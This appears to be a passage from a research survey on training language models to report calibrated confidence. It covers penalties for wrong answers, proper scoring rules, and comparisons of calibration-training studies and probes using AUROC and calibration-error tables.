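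### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward a model gains by guessing when it is uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes. Wang and colleagues' scoring gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at a confidence of at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Developers who want a model to answer only when its confidence is above $t$ can therefore set $\lambda$ to $t/(1-t)$.

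For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 0.6 confident expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 0.8 confident expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, such penalties barely changed how often models abstained. Training could teach a model to respond to them through repeated practice.

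The penalty sets a threshold for answering but doesn't improve the confidence that the model compares with it. Suppose a model would get six of ten questions right. If its confidence is 80% on five of them, four of which it would get right, and 40% on the other five, then at a threshold of 75% it answers only the first five and gets 80% of them right. If its confidence is 60% on all ten, it answers none of them at that threshold and all of them at any threshold below 60%, so no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

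The GPT-4o results from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues show how many right answers a model can lose when it abstains based on a weak signal. Per thousand questions, the option to abstain removed 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the option raises the score only when a wrong answer loses more than $337/229 \approx 1.5$ points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 60%.

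### Scoring the stated number

A penalty with a fixed threshold teaches a model when to answer, but it doesn't teach the model to state a probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets from one to the other by averaging over thresholds. To see how this works, multiply the scores above by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$. With $v = 1$ for a right answer and $v = 0$ for a wrong one, the score is $v - t$. A model that states confidence $p$ should answer at every threshold below $p$, so its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

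$$\int_0^p (v - t)\,dt = pv - \frac{p^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[v - (p - v)^2\right]$$

The bracket is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence $p$ (the Brier score for one answer). If the true chance of being right is $c$, the expected score is highest at $p = c$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Some plausible rewards are not proper, such as minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Under this reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected error of $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ if it states 60%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%, so it learns to claim certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that two recent training methods use rewards that are not proper. One of them uses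 the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. That measure is a fraction rather than simply right or wrong, so the problem should be milder there.

A proper rule rewards a model for reading its internal signal, but most of the reward may come from something simpler. Consider the same ten answers, six of them right:

| What the model states | Brier score |
|---|---|
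| 95% for every answer | 0.3625 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.24 |
| 80% or 40%, following its internal signal | 0.20 |

Lowering every confidence rating to 60% achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. A model in training can therefore get most of the reward by learning to state its average accuracy every time, so AUROC is again the better guide to whether its ratings depend on anything internal.

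By that measure, some training studies have achieved much more than a general lowering of confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA. The model answered a question, then rated its answer from 0 to 10 in a separate step. They converted the rating to a probability $\hat{p}$ and gave a reward of $\log \hat{p}$ for a right answer and $\log(1-\hat{p})$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 95% gives an average reward of $-1.23$, while stating 60% gives $-0.67$. They rewarded only the rating, so the training left the model's accuracy unchanged at 63%. They compared this method with an external probe trained on the hidden states, and tested both on two question sets not used in training.

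| Questions | Measure | Before training | Trained probe | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Calibration error | 0.346 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.586 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Calibration error | 0.448 | 0.210 | 0.115 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | AUROC | 0.508 | 0.551 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | Calibration error | 0.282 | 0.482 | 0.293 |
| CommonsenseQA | AUROC | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.639 |

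The ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on all three sets, although the gains were much smaller on the unfamiliar sets. On CommonsenseQA the calibration error didn't improve. So training on one kind of question helped the ratings rank answers to other kinds, but didn't always bring them closer to the model's actual accuracy. The same method raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.56–0.68 to 0.86–0.91 in four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

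Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state already contained information about correctness and that training taught the model to use it. Their results fit this explanation, but also two others. First, the untrained model's probabilities for the different ratings may already have depended on this information, but a bias towards high ratings may have hidden this in its printed ratings. The model rated most answers 8 or higher, and so many ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. Training could then have raised AUROC by correcting the bias, without creating a new connection between the information and the ratings. Second, training may have improved the information itself, since the trained model did better than the probe. That comparison is rough because the answers the probe judged were slightly less accurate.

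### Training the rating to depend on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue more specifically that models are overconfident because their confidence ratings hardly depend on the answer. They collected several different answers to each question and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible ratings for each answer. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, these probabilities mostly changed very little between answers. This could mean that the models ignore their answers, but a model that evaluates each answer and then gives nearly all of them a top rating would produce the same result.

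To reduce overconfidence, Seo and colleagues took TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had produced by random sampling. They then trained the model to give the two answers clearly different ratings that added up to 100%, with the higher rating for the right answer. One to two thousand examples were enough. They compared the result with *ConfTuner* (2025), which fine-tunes a model directly on a version of the Brier score. *ConfTuner* weights each rating's squared error by the probability that the model gives to that rating, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the rating closest to its true chance of being right.

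The table gives calibration error and AUROC. Both methods used only factual questions for training, while MMLU covers academic subjects and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

| Model and questions | Before training | *ConfTuner* | *ADVICE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 0.219 / 0.527 | 0.057 / 0.827 | 0.062 / 0.774 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.210 / 0.501 | 0.110 / 0.757 | 0.056 / 0.659 |
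| Gemma 2 9B, LogiQA | 0.391 / 0.509 | 0.184 / 0.714 | 0.119 / 0.578 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.328 / 0.516 | 0.081 / 0.803 | 0.145 / 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.353 / 0.515 | 0.360 / 0.708 | 0.287 / 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B, LogiQA | 0.518 / 0.521 | 0.248 / 0.631 | 0.356 / 0.593 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.169 / 0.562 | 0.052 / 0.663 | 0.104 / 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.269 / 0.508 | 0.139 / 0.582 | 0.086 / 0.692 |
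| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 0.538 / 0.505 | 0.286 / 0.544 | 0.230 / 0.579 |

Both methods helped on unfamiliar questions in nearly every case. AUROC rose less on these questions than on TriviaQA, but calibration error usually fell most on LogiQA, where it had started highest. Seo and colleagues write that their method beat *ConfTuner* in 19 of 24 comparisons on MMLU and LogiQA, but their table supports only 16. *ConfTuner* had the higher AUROC in every comparison on Gemma and Mistral, but not on Llama. For Llama, Seo and colleagues used a version that the *ConfTuner* team had already trained, whereas they trained the Gemma and Mistral versions on their own data. So where the training data matched, scoring each rating against the outcome, as *ConfTuner* does, separated right from wrong answers better than making the ratings differ between answers.

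The choice of pairs may explain part of this. In every training pair, the right answer was the one the model preferred, and the wrong answer was one it produced only sometimes. A model could learn to rate its preferred answer high and anything else low. That rule works on the training pairs but fails on the most important errors, those where the model's preferred answer is wrong.

### What the models learn to track

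Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found that training does tend to teach something close to this. They fine-tuned ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to pick the right option on multiple-choice questions. They read the prediction from a linear probe at the end of the network. They then asked whether it followed the model's accuracy or only the consistency of its answers:

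$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Suppose a question has four options, and a model puts 90% on a wrong one and 10% on the right one. Its accuracy is 0.1, and its consistency is $1 - 0.325/1.386 \approx 0.77$.

The models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy before training, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 after training. Part of the increase may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of the models' words, so the study shows more about what training can extract from a model than about the confidence the model would state.

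Whether the prediction followed the model's consistency or its accuracy depended on the questions. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B made predictions for new medical topics that correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although on many questions it kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the prediction correlated at 0.99 with accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that followed consistency again when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

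Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can read how concentrated its beliefs are on any question, but learns how accurate they are only in areas where it got feedback on its answers during training. A firmly held false belief may look the same to the model as a firmly held true one. If so, calibration training can teach a model to report its hesitation in any field, but can't teach it to notice confident errors in a new field, because it has no internal signal that distinguishes them from correct answers.

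*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B and fine-tuned the model to state the percentage that were correct as its confidence. The preregistered procedure failed. Removing a filter on the training examples then gave a strong positive result, but this is weaker evidence because the change came after the failure. The paper describes its training targets as coming from the model's own samples instead of an outside judge of correctness, but counting the correct samples requires an answer key.

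Kale trains a separate predictor instead of changing the language model, a method he calls future confidence distillation. He first trains a probe on the model's hidden states after the answer to predict whether the answer is correct, then trains a second predictor to reproduce the probe's output from the states before the answer. In his five open-weight models, probes on the states after the answer also had a lower calibration error than the models' ratings, by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logical ones and 0.06 in mathematics. With the second predictor, the system can estimate its reliability without generating an answer, which he says would take more than twice as much computation.

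| Questions | AUROC of a probe before the answer | After distillation | AUROC of the probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematical | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On these averages, distillation recovered between half and three quarters of the difference between the two probes. Kale reports different shares (66%, 59% and 32%), perhaps because he averaged over models differently. Predictors trained on one kind of question, such as factual ones, also worked on new datasets of that kind, but they did much worse on other kinds, such as mathematics.

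A user who asks one of Kale's models how sure it is would still get the old, poorly calibrated number. His predictors, like the steering repairs by Ji and colleagues and by Miao and Ungar, bypass the link between the model's internal uncertainty and what it says instead of training that link.

### Preference training

Much of the overconfidence that these methods try to remove may come from earlier training. Developers usually tune chat models with a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a reply. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that Jixuan Leng and colleagues found such reward models biased towards answers that state high confidence. A chat model trained to score well on them learns to sound sure even when it isn't. Zhao and colleagues also cite Leng's work, along with a 2023 study by He and colleagues, for the claim that post-training can make stated confidence worse.

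Miao and Ungar's results are consistent with this, since the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave much lower confidence ratings on average than the instruction-tuned version. But instruction tuning involves more than preference training, and a base model's ratings mean little.

Preference training can also reduce overconfidence if the preferences reward honest confidence. LACIE, a method from Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, trains a model on the reactions of a simulated listener. Its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.12 and its AUROC 0.72. The untrained model in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' study had 0.35 and 0.59, but the LACIE figures come from a separate experiment. Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the reward model so that it favours confidence only when the answer is right. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested them, neither changed calibration error much (0.33 and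 0.36), and both lowered AUROC and accuracy. They were testing a competing method, though, so a careful replication could give different results.

### Interventions before and after training

A higher AUROC after training shows that a model's words have become more informative, but not whether training connected them to a signal that already existed. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the hidden states in the same way before and after training and compare the effects. No published study seems to have done this with patching or ablation, but several come close.

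Seo and colleagues repeated a test in which they replaced the answer with meaningless padding and asked for a confidence rating. Before training, Llama and Mistral still gave high ratings. After training, they put most of their probability on the lowest ratings. Training had therefore made the ratings depend on whether an answer was present, but a model that had only learned to give low ratings to unreadable answers would also pass this test.

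*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B with a calibrated version of itself, layer by layer. Calibration training moved wrong answers from high to low confidence ratings and changed the ratings of right answers less. The paper attributes this to a sharper conversion from hidden states to ratings in the late layers. The paper also describes a model trained to write a special marker when it becomes unsure during its reasoning, which seemed to change the underlying computation more deeply. The layer comparison supports the idea that training can improve the connection between the internal signal and the stated rating without replacing the signal, but it is decoding evidence and has the usual limits.

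*Represented but misread* (2026), which studied how well models judge who wrote a text, supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on two thousand correctly labelled examples improved the models' judgments of texts similar to the training ones but worsened their judgments of texts with different cues. Probe results on the hidden states barely changed in either case. If the same holds for confidence, calibration training would leave the internal signal intact but could teach the model to read it in a way that misleads it in other domains.

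There is little evidence that training damages the signal itself. Yax and colleagues' fine-tuned networks could no longer answer questions, but only because the team trained them solely to predict accuracy. Seo and colleagues found accuracy unchanged, as did Bani-Harouni and colleagues, but a model can keep its accuracy and still lose information about which of its answers are wrong. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) measured that information more directly with meta-$d'$, which indicates how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning widened the average gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, while meta-$d'$ changed by −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.42. That interval is wide enough to include a sizeable gain or loss.
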